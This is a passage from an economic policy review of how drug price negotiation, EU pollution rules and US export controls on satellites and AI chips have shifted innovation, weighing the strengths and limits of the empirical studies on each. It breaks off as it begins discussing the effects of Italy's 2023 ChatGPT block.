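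*Sustaining pharmaceutical innovation after the Inflation Reduction Act* reports that research spending, biotechnology investment, mergers and licensing all rose in the six quarters after the law compared with the six before. This comparison has the same flaw as Peltzman's, but here it could hide harm from the law rather than exaggerate it, because the earlier quarters include a biotechnology slump and the later rise could reflect a general recovery. INET's *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact on Pharmaceutical Innovation*, which also found record research spending, warns that the changes are not necessarily a response to the law.

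Together, the studies rule out a collapse in drug research. They are consistent with a small shift away from pills, probably concentrated in diseases of old age and in late tests of existing drugs. The trial data may have been collected too early to show much, since the first negotiated prices took effect only in 2026.

### An older shift towards biologics

Companies were moving towards biologics long before 2022. According to *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, biologics made up a growing share of new approvals, reaching nearly 50% in 2023. Development takes about ten years, so companies had chosen almost all of those drugs before the 2022 law existed. Biologics also have more patents and a higher success rate in trials.

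Biologics also earn more. In Vogel and colleagues' data, the median successful biologic had earned $9.0 billion worldwide after nine years, while the median small-molecule drug had earned $5.5 billion after 13. Researchers who start their comparison in 2022 can easily mistake this older trend for an effect of the law. Zheng and colleagues found no sign of the trend in their data, where trials of both kinds of drug had been stable before the law, but investment and approvals may not have been.

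### Attempts to change the rule

The drug industry's preferred remedy is the EPIC Act, a bill that would give pills 13 years before Medicare's negotiated prices apply, as biologics already get. *Inflation Reduction Act Is Negotiating the United States Out of Drug Innovation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues for the bill. It would cost about $10 billion over a decade, according to a preliminary CBO estimate reported by Axios (2025). *EPIC Act Would Be A Multi-Billion Dollar Pharma Windfall*, from Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes the bill, calculates that a 13-year rule would have protected five of the first ten drugs that Medicare selected and eight of the next fifteen. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the health department to propose changes to the Inflation Reduction Act, including to the shorter period for pills, known as the pill penalty (Perry, Barbieri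 and Fleisher, *Access Deferred Is Access Denied*, 2025).

Giving both pills and biologics nine years would remove the same distortion and save Medicare money. Vogel and colleagues' revenue figures support this option because successful biologics earn more in nine years than successful pills do in 13. The change would also reduce the reward for developing biologics, so total research might fall slightly.

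Congress widened the exemption of rare-disease drugs from Medicare price negotiation in its tax and budget law of July 2025. The original exemption covered drugs approved for a single rare disease, so a company that won approval for a second one could lose it. That gave companies a reason not to test such drugs on other diseases. The new exemption also covers drugs approved for several rare diseases. It will cost Medicare $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *People with Medicare Will Face Higher Costs for Some Orphan Drugs*.

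The difference between pills and biologics was still in force in June 2026, when NPC published its update. In November the agency that runs Medicare wrote the negotiation framework into its regulations (Kansteiner, 2026, *CMS makes it official, codifying Medicare drug price negotiations established under IRA*). It also announced 2028 prices for 13 more drugs (Gardner, 2026, *Medicare sets 2028 prices for 13 new drugs under Biden-era law*). Later studies will have to separate the rule's effects from those of the Trump administration's other drug pricing measures, which began with a May 2025 order to tie American prices to those abroad.

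## Pollution rules and the technologies around them

Governments write pollution rules partly to move research from dirty technologies to clean ones, whereas any shift in research from pills to biologics caused by the American drug price law was unintended. Economists have studied the effects of pollution rules for decades.

### The Porter hypothesis and crowding out

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, firms look for inventions that use less of it. A rule that makes pollution expensive should therefore produce cleaner technology. In the 1990s, Michael Porter, a business scholar at Harvard, went further and argued that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that offset some or all of the cost of complying, an idea known as the *Porter hypothesis*. A paint factory that has to capture its solvent fumes might learn to reuse the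 solvent and save more than it spent on the equipment. The obvious objection is that a profit-seeking firm would have found such savings without a rule.

Guarini and Meliciani (2024), in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness*, test three versions of the idea that environmental rules spur innovation, using countries' exports. The weak version is that rules lead to more innovation, whether or not it pays for itself. The narrow version is that flexible rules, such as a price on pollution, lead to more innovation than rules that prescribe equipment. The strong version is that the innovation more than covers the cost of the rules, so the regulated firms become more competitive.

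Even the weak version may fail if clean research displaces other research, which economists call *crowding out*. A firm with ten engineers that assigns three to cutting emissions has seven left for everything else. Its clean patents rise, but the gain in innovation is smaller than it looks because the rule has partly redirected research the firm would have done anyway. To detect this, researchers have to count the firm's other patents too.

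### The EU carbon market

The EU's carbon market began in 2005 and covered about 12,000 power stations and industrial plants in 24 countries. These plants produced roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gases. Each plant must hand over enough permits every year to cover its emissions, and the number of permits shrinks over time. A company that cuts its emissions cheaply can sell its spare permits to one that cannot.

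Emissions covered by the market have fallen faster than those from comparable sectors elsewhere. Bogachev and Venmans (2026) warn that other events, such as the American shale gas boom, make it hard to attribute the difference to the market on that evidence alone. They compare plants inside the market with similar plants outside it in the same country and sector.

In *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) made the same kind of comparison for patents. The market covers only plants above a certain size, such as steel plants that can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. Companies do their research at the level of the firm, so the patents of two similar firms can be compared when only one owns a plant just large enough to be covered.

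The researchers identified 5,568 regulated firms and were able to match 3,428 of them to 4,373 unregulated firms in the same country and narrow industry, with similar sales, age and earlier patents. The two groups also had similar numbers of employees, which the researchers had not used in the matching. They compared the change in each firm's patents at the European Patent Office between 2000–2004 and 2005–2009.

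Most firms file no low-carbon patents, which makes averages misleading. Calel and Dechezleprêtre instead subtracted the same number of patents from each regulated firm's count, stopping at zero, and looked for the number that made regulated and unregulated firms most alike. They found that number was two patents per firm.

| | Matched firms | All regulated firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,428 | 5,568 |
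| Low-carbon patents filed, 2005–2009 | 316 | 2,189 |
| Of which due to the carbon market | 84 | 183 |
| Rise in low-carbon patents | 36.2% | 9.1% |
| Rise in other patents | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The study's best-known result, a rise of about 10% across all regulated firms, is an extrapolation, because the matched firms filed only a seventh of the regulated firms' low-carbon patents. The calculation assumes that the large inventors left out of the comparison also added at most two patents each. If they had responded in the same proportion as the matched firms, the market would have produced about 580 extra patents, not 183.

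Either way, the effect on Europe was small. Low-carbon patenting surged after 2005, and 183 patents would account for about 2% of the increase, while 580 would account for about 6%. Rising oil prices are one possible explanation for the rest. The permit price was also low, averaging around €10 a tonne between 2005 and 2009. If passed on in full, that would have raised industrial energy prices by about 5%. Based on the 1970s energy crisis, Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that such an increase would raise the share of energy-saving patents by less than 2%.

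The least reassuring check replaced the European comparison firms with American ones, which turned the estimated gain of two patents into a statistically insignificant loss of one. If unregulated European firms had also been inventing more because of the market, the switch should have increased the estimate. American low-carbon patenting may have grown faster for other reasons, and firms in the same country and industry are a better comparison. Still, the result makes the gain less certain.

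### Did clean research crowd out the rest?

Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no crowding out, as the regulated firms' other patents rose slightly. This was a mild test, because the matched firms filed roughly 16,000 other patents, and losing one for each of the 84 extra low-carbon patents would have cut that total by only about 0.5%. Companies also received most of their permits free in these years, and Calel and Dechezleprêtre suggest that the resulting profits may have made it easier to fund research projects that firms had shelved. A rule that only imposed costs might have reduced other research more.

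A European Central Bank paper, *The impact of environmental regulation on clean innovation* (2024), reaches a similar result for environmental policy in general. When policy tightened, heavily polluting firms patented more clean technology, while their other patenting hardly changed. The paper mostly finds no significant effect at the country level, probably because a strong response by a few firms disappears in an average over many, which is also why the carbon market barely shows in Europe's total.

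Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked for spillovers to firms outside the market. They studied 2,784 unregulated firms that had once filed a patent jointly with a regulated firm, since these were likely to sell technology to it or buy technology from it. These firms' low-carbon patents did not change significantly compared with those of similar firms. Their other patents fell slightly, but this result disappeared under further checks.

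### Car makers and their suppliers

A European rule on cars seems to have affected firms it does not bind. The EU limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each maker sells, adjusted for weight. The limit was 130 grams per kilometre from 2015 and 95 grams from 2020, the most demanding target in the world at the time. A maker that exceeds its limit pays a fine for every car sold. Makers can offset high-emission cars with cleaner ones and can pool their fleets with other makers.

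Suppliers have no duties under this rule, but they do much of the industry's research. Gessner (2026), in *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, measured how far each maker was from the 2020 target of 95 grams. A maker averaging 114 grams was 20% above it. Gessner gave each of 339 suppliers a score based on the makers it had supplied between 2010 and 2015.

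Comparing suppliers directly would be misleading, because a carmaker that launches an electric car closes its gap to the carbon dioxide limit and also buys from electric-car specialists. Less pressure would therefore appear to go with more clean invention. To avoid this problem, Gessner used the Volkswagen scandal, which changed the pressure for reasons unrelated to suppliers' inventions. Many carmakers had relied on diesel cars to meet the limit because they emit less carbon dioxide than petrol cars of the same weight. In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated in tests for nitrogen oxides, a different pollutant. Diesel's share of the European market fell from over 50% to 34% by 2019, which affected some carmakers much more than others.

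The table shows how suppliers' patents changed in the year after their customers' gap widened by one percentage point.

| Type of patent | Change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (electric, hybrid and fuel-cell cars) | +12.6% | Yes |
| Grey (making combustion engines emit less) | −9.2% | Only marginally |
| Dirty (combustion engines in general) | −3.9% | No |
| All car-related technology | +1.0% | No |

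An average supplier produces about 1.5 more clean patents a year. These seem to replace some work on better engines, while the total stays about the same. But the margin of error for the total runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 9%, so some crowding out or overall growth remains possible.

The size of the effect does not generalize to the whole industry, because suppliers that already held clean patents account for all of it, and the method produces a usable estimate only for Asian suppliers, not European ones. If the effect held for all suppliers, the tightening of the target between 2015 and 2020 would have increased clean patents by 89% a year, which Gessner acknowledges is more than they grew.

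Makers that lost more of their diesel advantage in the diesel scandal moved closer to the target, although they were expected to move further from it. Gessner's plausible explanation is that the makers under most pressure held on to their diesel sales. Gessner also argues that the method requires only that suppliers' earlier ties to diesel-reliant makers be unrelated to later inventions. Still, the finding makes it harder to treat the scandal as an outside shock.

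The rule also seems to have changed whom car makers buy from. Gessner looked at possible pairings of 24 makers with suppliers in 2021 and 2022. For each additional point in a maker's 2019 gap, the maker was 0.46 percentage points more likely to form a link with a supplier that held both clean and grey patents. The effect was not significant for suppliers with only one of the two. Makers apparently wanted help with combustion engines as well as electric cars.

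The difference from the carbon market's partner firms probably reflects the strength of both the rule and the relationship. Car makers faced heavy fines, while carbon permits were cheap. Car makers and their suppliers often work together for more than eight years, and suppliers develop parts for particular makers, whereas firms linked by a joint patent may have shared only one project, decades earlier. The pressure on car makers gave suppliers customers with a problem to solve, while suppliers to the implant industry faced lawsuits themselves and left that market.

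### Air quality limits and neighbouring regions

The EU also limits the concentration of pollutants in the air. More than 4,000 monitoring stations measure it, and where a concentration exceeds its limit, the authorities must draw up a plan to reduce it. They can choose the measures, from traffic restrictions to support for cleaner equipment. The limits took effect in 2005 for small particles and in 2010 for nitrogen dioxide.

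Bagayev, Kogler and Lochard (2025), in *Does environmental regulation drive specialisation in green innovation?*, studied patents in 654 technology classes and 273 European regions from 1999 to 2015. They asked whether inventors in regions that exceeded a pollution limit moved towards technologies that reduce climate change. The limits exist to protect health, so any effect on climate technology is a spillover.

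According to the study's 2022 draft, breaking the particle limit increased patents in clean energy by 8.2% and in cleaner industrial processes by 6.2%. For nitrogen dioxide, the increases were 13.5% and 12.7%. Green transport patents did not change, perhaps because national and European car policies matter more to them. The researchers repeated the test with invented limits slightly below the real ones and found no effect, which suggests that the legal duty mattered, not just dirty air.

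Patenting also rose in ordinary technologies related to the green ones. Inventions for capturing carbon dioxide, for example, draw on general methods of separating gases. Bagayev and colleagues found that patents in related classes rose by about 10% after a breach of the particle limit and 22% after a breach of the nitrogen dioxide limit. Green patents as a whole rose by only 3% and 5%, respectively.

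These increases are all relative to unrelated technologies in the same region. The method removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers all of a region's patents in a given year, including any general harm from the rules. The study therefore shows that the rules changed the mix of inventions, but not whether total invention rose or fell, so it cannot rule out crowding out.

Some of the green gain also came from losses in other regions. When other regions in the same country broke the particle limit, a region's own patents shifted away from green technology. The estimates imply that a region would have about 18% fewer clean energy patents if all the other regions were in breach than if none were. For whole countries, the researchers found no effect of the particle limits on green patents, so the regional gains may have been mostly patenting that moved between regions. The nitrogen dioxide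 limits caused no such losses in other regions, and their effect on clean energy patents remained visible nationally.

### National and regional rules in Spain

Mora-Sanguinetti, Peñasco and Spruk (2025), in *The Impact of "Green Regulation" on Firms' Innovation*, a Banque de France working paper, examined what happens to innovation when national and regional governments both write rules. They used text analysis to count Spanish regulations at both levels on renewable energy, energy efficiency, transport and pollution, and related the counts to firms' innovation from 2008 to 2022.

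Innovation increased with the number of national rules, while regional rules had mixed or negligible effects. When national and regional governments both legislated, innovation still increased, but by less than with national rules alone. Mora-Sanguinetti and colleagues attribute this to fragmentation, which requires firms working in several regions to learn different and sometimes conflicting requirements.

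The explanation is reasonable, but the study counts legal texts, so a minor amendment can weigh as much as a major reform. It does not measure whether particular rules conflicted. National rules also apply to every region at about the same time, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other national changes, such as the recovery from Spain's long economic crisis.

In the air quality study, regions also chose their own measures, but green patenting grew. The Spanish result may differ because the EU set the same limit for every region and let regions choose only how to meet it. A firm with an effective filter could sell it in any region over the limit. Spanish regions could set different requirements, which would split the market for a new technology.

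### Measurement, freedom and substitutes

The European rules on carbon, cars and air encouraged useful work in related fields, probably because in each case regulators could measure the outcome, firms or regions could choose how to achieve it, and cleaner alternatives already existed. None of the studies tests these features separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

When regulators can measure a harm, they can reward any way of reducing it. If they can count tonnes of carbon, for example, they don't need to know how a factory cut its emissions. Where harm is hard to measure, regulators usually rely on something easier to observe. European law identified risky crops by breeding technique, so a breeder gained nothing by showing that an edited plant was harmless. American rules on pathogens used lists and descriptions of experiments, because nobody can measure how much a particular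 experiment raises the chance of an outbreak.

Even a good measure covers only part of the harm. The limit on carbon dioxide favoured diesel cars, which emit more nitrogen oxides, so it improved one outcome and worsened another. Volkswagen's cars passed their nitrogen oxide tests in the laboratory, but some emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road. Companies will find it easier to manipulate measures that are vaguer than exhaust emissions.

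Rules that let firms choose how to comply depend on a way to measure compliance. European privacy law also leaves the method to organisations, but they cannot measure whether they have done enough, and many responded cautiously instead of experimenting. Regulators can provide certainty without measurement by prescribing procedures, but then a firm that finds a better procedure has no reason to use it.

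Whether innovators responded to regulation depended on whether they already had an alternative. Only car suppliers that already held clean patents increased their clean inventions. Similarly, AI developers could shift slightly towards data-saving methods under European privacy law because those methods already existed. A scientist who studies how tuberculosis resists antibiotics has no substitute for the bacterium, so a ban on the experiments ends the work.

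Pollution rules can also prompt little invention when companies can easily comply using existing methods. In the carbon market's first years, power companies cut emissions largely by running gas plants more and coal plants less. After the United States began trading permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995, many power stations switched to low-sulphur coal, and patents on sulphur dioxide controls fell steeply. Both programmes achieved their main purpose of cutting pollution cheaply, but neither produced much new technology.

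The difficulty is greater when harm is hard to measure, because it may be impossible to show that an alternative is safer. Gas is cleaner than coal by a known amount, but nobody has a comparable figure for how much privacy synthetic data protects or how much using a weakened strain of a pathogen reduces risk. Regulators may therefore hesitate to exempt these alternatives, and firms have less reason to invest in them.

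## Export controls on satellites and computer chips

Export controls limit the sale of goods that could strengthen a foreign military. Officials cannot measure that danger directly, so they list the goods they consider sensitive. American controls on satellites and AI chips both started from such lists, and both changed trade in unlisted products and with unlisted customers.

### Satellites as munitions

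The United States has two main sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules for civilian goods, including *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce rules are more flexible and exempt many exports to certain countries, as the law firm Milbank explains.

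*The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), a commentary published by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how commercial satellites moved between the two systems. The government treated them as munitions from 1976 and moved them to the Commerce rules in 1996. In the mid-1990s two Chinese rockets failed while carrying satellites for American customers. The American companies Hughes and Loral took part in the investigations, and members of Congress feared that their advice had helped China improve its missiles. A 1998 law returned satellites to the munitions list from March 1999. The companies' violations had mainly concerned information about rockets, which the satellite export licences had never covered.

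Congress wanted to keep military technology from China, so lost business with China was a direct effect of the export controls, while lost sales of satellite parts to Canada or France were a spillover.

### One part and the whole satellite

The spillover came largely from ITAR's *see-through rule*, which applies ITAR to any foreign product that contains an ITAR-controlled part. The Commerce rules usually ignore American content below a certain share of a product's value, but ITAR has no such minimum. A French satellite with one controlled American valve therefore needed American permission to be sold or launched, and the United States would not allow its launch on a Chinese rocket.

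Suppose a European valve costs $100,000 more than an American one. The satellite will earn its maker $20 million, but using the American valve brings a 2% risk of losing the sale because a licence is delayed or refused. The expected loss is $400,000, four times the saving, so the maker buys the European valve. The American valve would save money on one part but put the earnings from the whole satellite at risk. Suppliers of implant materials faced a similar imbalance.

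Replacing a part to escape a rule is called *designing out*. The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) describes a second ITAR-free satellite, Indosat's Palapa-D, which Thales was building for a Chinese launch in 2009. An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite equipment, told the magazine that his company had reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licensing delays were "unacceptable". These examples show that companies designed out American parts, but not how much this cost American industry.

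### The fall and recovery in market share

The most widely quoted evidence comes from *U.S. Space Industry* (2007), an Air Force Research Laboratory study with the Commerce Department, which found that the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05. For commercial satellites, The Space Review, an online magazine, gives an average American share of 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards, but says export rules were not the only cause.

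Hoffner thinks the rules had much less effect than these figures suggest. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually three or more years after the order. Many of the satellites launched in 1996–98 had therefore been ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were still classified as munitions, so the "before" period was not free of the controls. But the delay also makes the later fall fit the 1999 change fairly well, because many of the satellites launched in 2002–05 would have been ordered after it.

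The telecommunications slump came at almost the same time. The satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and Teledesic cancelled its planned network. A slump lowers the American share only if American manufacturers lose more than others, which is plausible because American operators were among the worst hit. Foreign capability was also growing. China launched a test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000, and CSIS noted in 2008 that imagery and navigation services once available to only a few governments were now sold commercially.

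The American share recovered while satellites were still on the munitions list, which is the best evidence against lasting harm. It was returning to its pre-1999 level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. The share might have been higher without the controls, but they clearly did not drive American manufacturers out of the market.

Market share does not show whether parts makers lost sales, though, because it measures only who builds the satellites. If a French manufacturer replaces American valves and circuits with European ones, American suppliers lose sales, but the American share of satellite manufacturing does not change.

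### What the industry reported

The best source on suppliers is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014), which covers 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations. Between 2009 and 2012, 995 of them used the export control system for space-related goods or services. About 35% of those 995 reported lost sales, which the bureau estimated at $988 million to $2 billion in total.

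A few organisations accounted for most of the losses. Thirty-four reported losing more than $10 million each, including two that reported losing more than $100 million, for a total of at least $520 million. Most of the others lost less than $2 million.

The total is $247 million to $500 million a year, compared with the 2007 study's estimate of $588 million a year for 2003–06. The later survey reached far more organisations and covered the Commerce rules as well as ITAR, so its total should have been higher if nothing had changed. Losses had probably fallen before the reform, as the recovery in market share also suggests. However, some companies may have stopped bidding for foreign contracts and so had no lost sales to report.

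| Effect reported in the 2014 survey | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Avoided exporting products under ITAR | 336 |
| Foreign customers designed out or avoided American products | 257 |
| Foreign firms offered ITAR-free products | 223 |
| Avoided exporting products under the Commerce rules | 201 |
| New foreign competitors appeared | 128 |
| Changed space research spending | 100 |
| Dropped or altered a space business line | 83 |
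| Moved production or research abroad | 19 |

The figures for designing out and ITAR-free products come from Hoffner's summary of the survey. According to one company, European customers asked local suppliers to copy its products, and the copies then competed with the originals in the United States. The European suppliers had lower costs because they could sell to more countries.

Export controls affected research most at universities. Of the 46 universities that used the export control system, 28% had changed their research spending because of it, compared with 9% of companies. Universities export few goods, but the Commerce rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign student or professor as an export, even on an American campus. Some universities turned down projects because foreign staff could not take part. Companies mostly gave commercial reasons, and one asked "why develop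 products with limited customers?"

Uncertainty about what the control list covered also stopped sales that the rules may have allowed. A large company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it found the rules too hard to interpret, even though the supplier had said the magnets were not controlled.

The survey was compulsory, so its respondents were not only companies with complaints. But it asked about eight kinds of harm and had no comparison group, and the respondents had an interest in looser rules. The Commerce Department was due to take over most of the satellite controls from the State Department later that year. The survey is good evidence that designing out was widespread but weaker evidence of the harm it caused.

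### The 2013 and 2014 reforms

Congress allowed the change in its defence law for fiscal year 2013, and the change took effect on 10 November 2014. Most communications satellites, some imaging satellites and radiation-hardened chips moved to the Commerce Department's rules, according to *U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls*. Hundreds of thousands of specific parts also moved, according to slides by the Commerce official Kevin Wolf.

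The reform also weakened the see-through rule. A satellite under the Commerce rules now generally stays under them even if it contains certain parts from the munitions list. A European manufacturer therefore took on much less regulatory risk by using an American valve.

The reform changed almost nothing for China. Congress kept the embargo, so a satellite with any American content still could not go there. Hoffner points out that China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites, and the reform did not help American suppliers compete for it.

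By then Thales Alenia Space had abandoned its ITAR-free line. SpaceNews reports that the company blamed the State Department for trying to bring every nut and bolt under ITAR. Hoffner reports that investigators found the main model had never been ITAR-free, because American suppliers such as Aeroflex had shipped parts without the required licences. Both accounts suggest that manufacturers struggle to avoid a country's parts when they cannot be sure which parts that country controls.

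### Chip controls and American suppliers

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and some computers and assemblies that contain them, as described in CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. The controls aimed to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's military development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The United States already restricted exports to particular buyers through the *Entity List*, which the Commerce Department has kept since 1997. American firms need a licence to supply controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the list, and the department usually refuses it.

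*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, covers 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers were added to this list or two related ones between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% relative to the wider market. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion.

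The researchers also compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. Revenue at the affected suppliers fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not change significantly.

The controls were meant to cut off the listed customers, but the affected suppliers also ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50% to 75% more often than the comparison firms did, and they formed at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. An exporter can be liable if its customer resells controlled goods to a listed company, so dropping a legal customer may be safer. The suppliers found no replacement customers in the United States or allied countries over the next three years.

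The comparison is fairly convincing. American rivals could not take over the listed customers, so little of that loss was business moving to the comparison group. Some unlisted customers may have moved to other American firms, which would make the harm to American industry smaller than the harm to these suppliers. For the revenue and employment estimates, the researchers left out 17 suppliers whose shares reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. Choosing firms partly by their share price reactions could exaggerate the losses, although the researchers report similar but less precise results with all suppliers included.

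Nearly all of these listings came before October 2022, so the estimates are weak evidence about the effects of the newer chip rules. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined research spending, patents and earnings calls since 2017 at 30 leading chip companies in the United States and allied countries, and found no substantial evidence of harm to innovation. AI companies' enormous chip purchases during part of this period could have hidden a loss. Still, the result fits the New York study, in which suppliers cut jobs but not long-term investment.

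The usual warning is that lost Chinese sales will eventually reduce American research budgets. ITIF (2025) modelled this effect for a complete loss of the Chinese market, so its results are forecasts for a hypothetical case.

### Chinese firms' patents and suppliers

Crosignani and colleagues found that Chinese companies on the export control lists replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, leaving their total number of suppliers about the same. Suppliers from other countries, especially US allies, also earned more revenue after their Chinese customers were listed. For example, Chinese companies bought chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML for years before the Dutch government restricted the sales.

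Studies disagree on whether export controls increase Chinese innovation. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a 2007 American rule on goods with both civilian and military uses. They compared firms that imported the controlled goods with firms that imported goods just left off the list. The affected firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Patents in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, and patents on other topics by 41.6%.

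The rise in research on other topics suggests that firms did not cut their existing work to do the new research. It also casts doubt on whether the export controls caused the whole increase, since a firm replacing a missing import has no obvious need to invent more on other topics. China launched a long-term plan for domestic technology in 2006, and if its subsidies favoured the goods on the American list, the estimate would include their effect too.

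In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for the Entity List. Patenting by listed Chinese firms fell, and the decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American partners. Patenting in the affected technology fields also fell among American firms with Chinese collaborators, a spillover onto the country that imposed the rule.

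Both results may be right. A company that loses an imported component can have its engineers work on a substitute, but it cannot easily replace the knowledge of a research partner. Cao and colleagues also found smaller losses among firms that already had many patents and in fields where China was close to the American level. Existing patents mattered in a similar way for car suppliers under the European emissions limits.

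*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applications at the Chinese patent office fell by 12% to 40% in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones. Chinese companies also filed fewer applications abroad, including outside the United States. The paper suggests that losing American customers reduced their incentive to innovate. But companies patent where they expect to sell, so they may file less abroad because they have lost markets there, even if they are inventing as much as before.

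Chinese companies are clearly using more domestic chips and equipment, and CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls have made the switch more urgent. It is hard to say how much of the change the controls caused. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), which links 6.7 million Chinese patents to the scientific papers they probably drew on, describes a broad move away from foreign science. Some of the substitution since 2022 would probably have happened without the controls.

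### Did scarcity make Chinese AI more efficient?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model in January 2025, a Brookings article argued that export controls on chips "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less computing power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites this and other arguments against the controls. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes a similar case using the Chinese company Tencent, whose Hunyuan-Large model ran on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the controls did not then cover. It argues that more efficient software had eroded much of the advantage the controls were supposed to protect.

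This would be another case of scarcity directing invention, as Hicks expected, like the slight shift towards data-saving AI methods under European privacy law. The evidence on computing power is much weaker than the evidence on privacy law, because it consists of individual cases rather than estimates. American developers also want cheaper models, so some of the same methods would have appeared anyway. To isolate the effect of the controls, researchers would have to show that Chinese developers' efficiency improved faster after October 2022 than that of developers with unrestricted access to chips.

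Even that comparison would be imperfect. Gupta and colleagues report that Chinese laboratories were also using restricted chips, so the controls only partly limited their supply. Chinese developers have published many of their methods, and American companies can apply them to far more chips. The controls could therefore have made AI more efficient everywhere while still reducing what Chinese developers could build.

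### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department issued a new rule in November 2026, which took effect on the 19th. Its purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from an American law firm, describes its main provisions:

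- Anyone exporting advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.
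- Most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule is gone. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some AI *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns in training. The department had stopped enforcing it in May 2025, though it used export controls against two AI models in June 2026.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

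A separate rule would extend the Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, it will cover some customers that cautious suppliers had already dropped.

Like ITAR's rule for satellite parts, the data centre control has a see-through provision, which applies to American chips built into foreign-made equipment, however small a share of it they make up. One large Chinese client can also bring all the advanced chips destined for a data centre under the licence requirement, just as one American valve did for a French satellite.

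An operator in Malaysia, for example, could turn the Chinese client away, as American suppliers did with unlisted customers. It could also serve the client from a separate facility, but the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, so that facility could not share work with the operator's other sites in this way. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether they need to separate these customers.

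The remaining option is to build without American chips. This is harder than avoiding American parts was for satellite makers, who needed only a European valve, because the controls also cover some foreign chips made with American technology. The operator would need chips made without American software or machines.

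## Early effects of limits placed directly on AI

The export rule of November 2026 limits Chinese companies' use of AI by controlling the chips that AI runs on. Governments have also cut off access to AI systems themselves. In spring 2023 Italy's privacy regulator forced ChatGPT offline there for four weeks, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

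### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI found a fault in ChatGPT that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. On 31 March the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. The authority said, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting such data in bulk to train its models. OpenAI blocked all Italian internet addresses the same day. It restored the service in Italy on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

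Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT over concerns about OpenAI's handling of data, so any work that Italian programmers or financial analysts lost is a spillover. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the block suits research unusually well. It surprised investors, and the regulator acted to protect privacy rather than in response to ChatGPT's effects on the economy. The block also applied only in Italy, so researchers could compare Italians with people in similar countries who kept their access.

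### Three estimates for programmers

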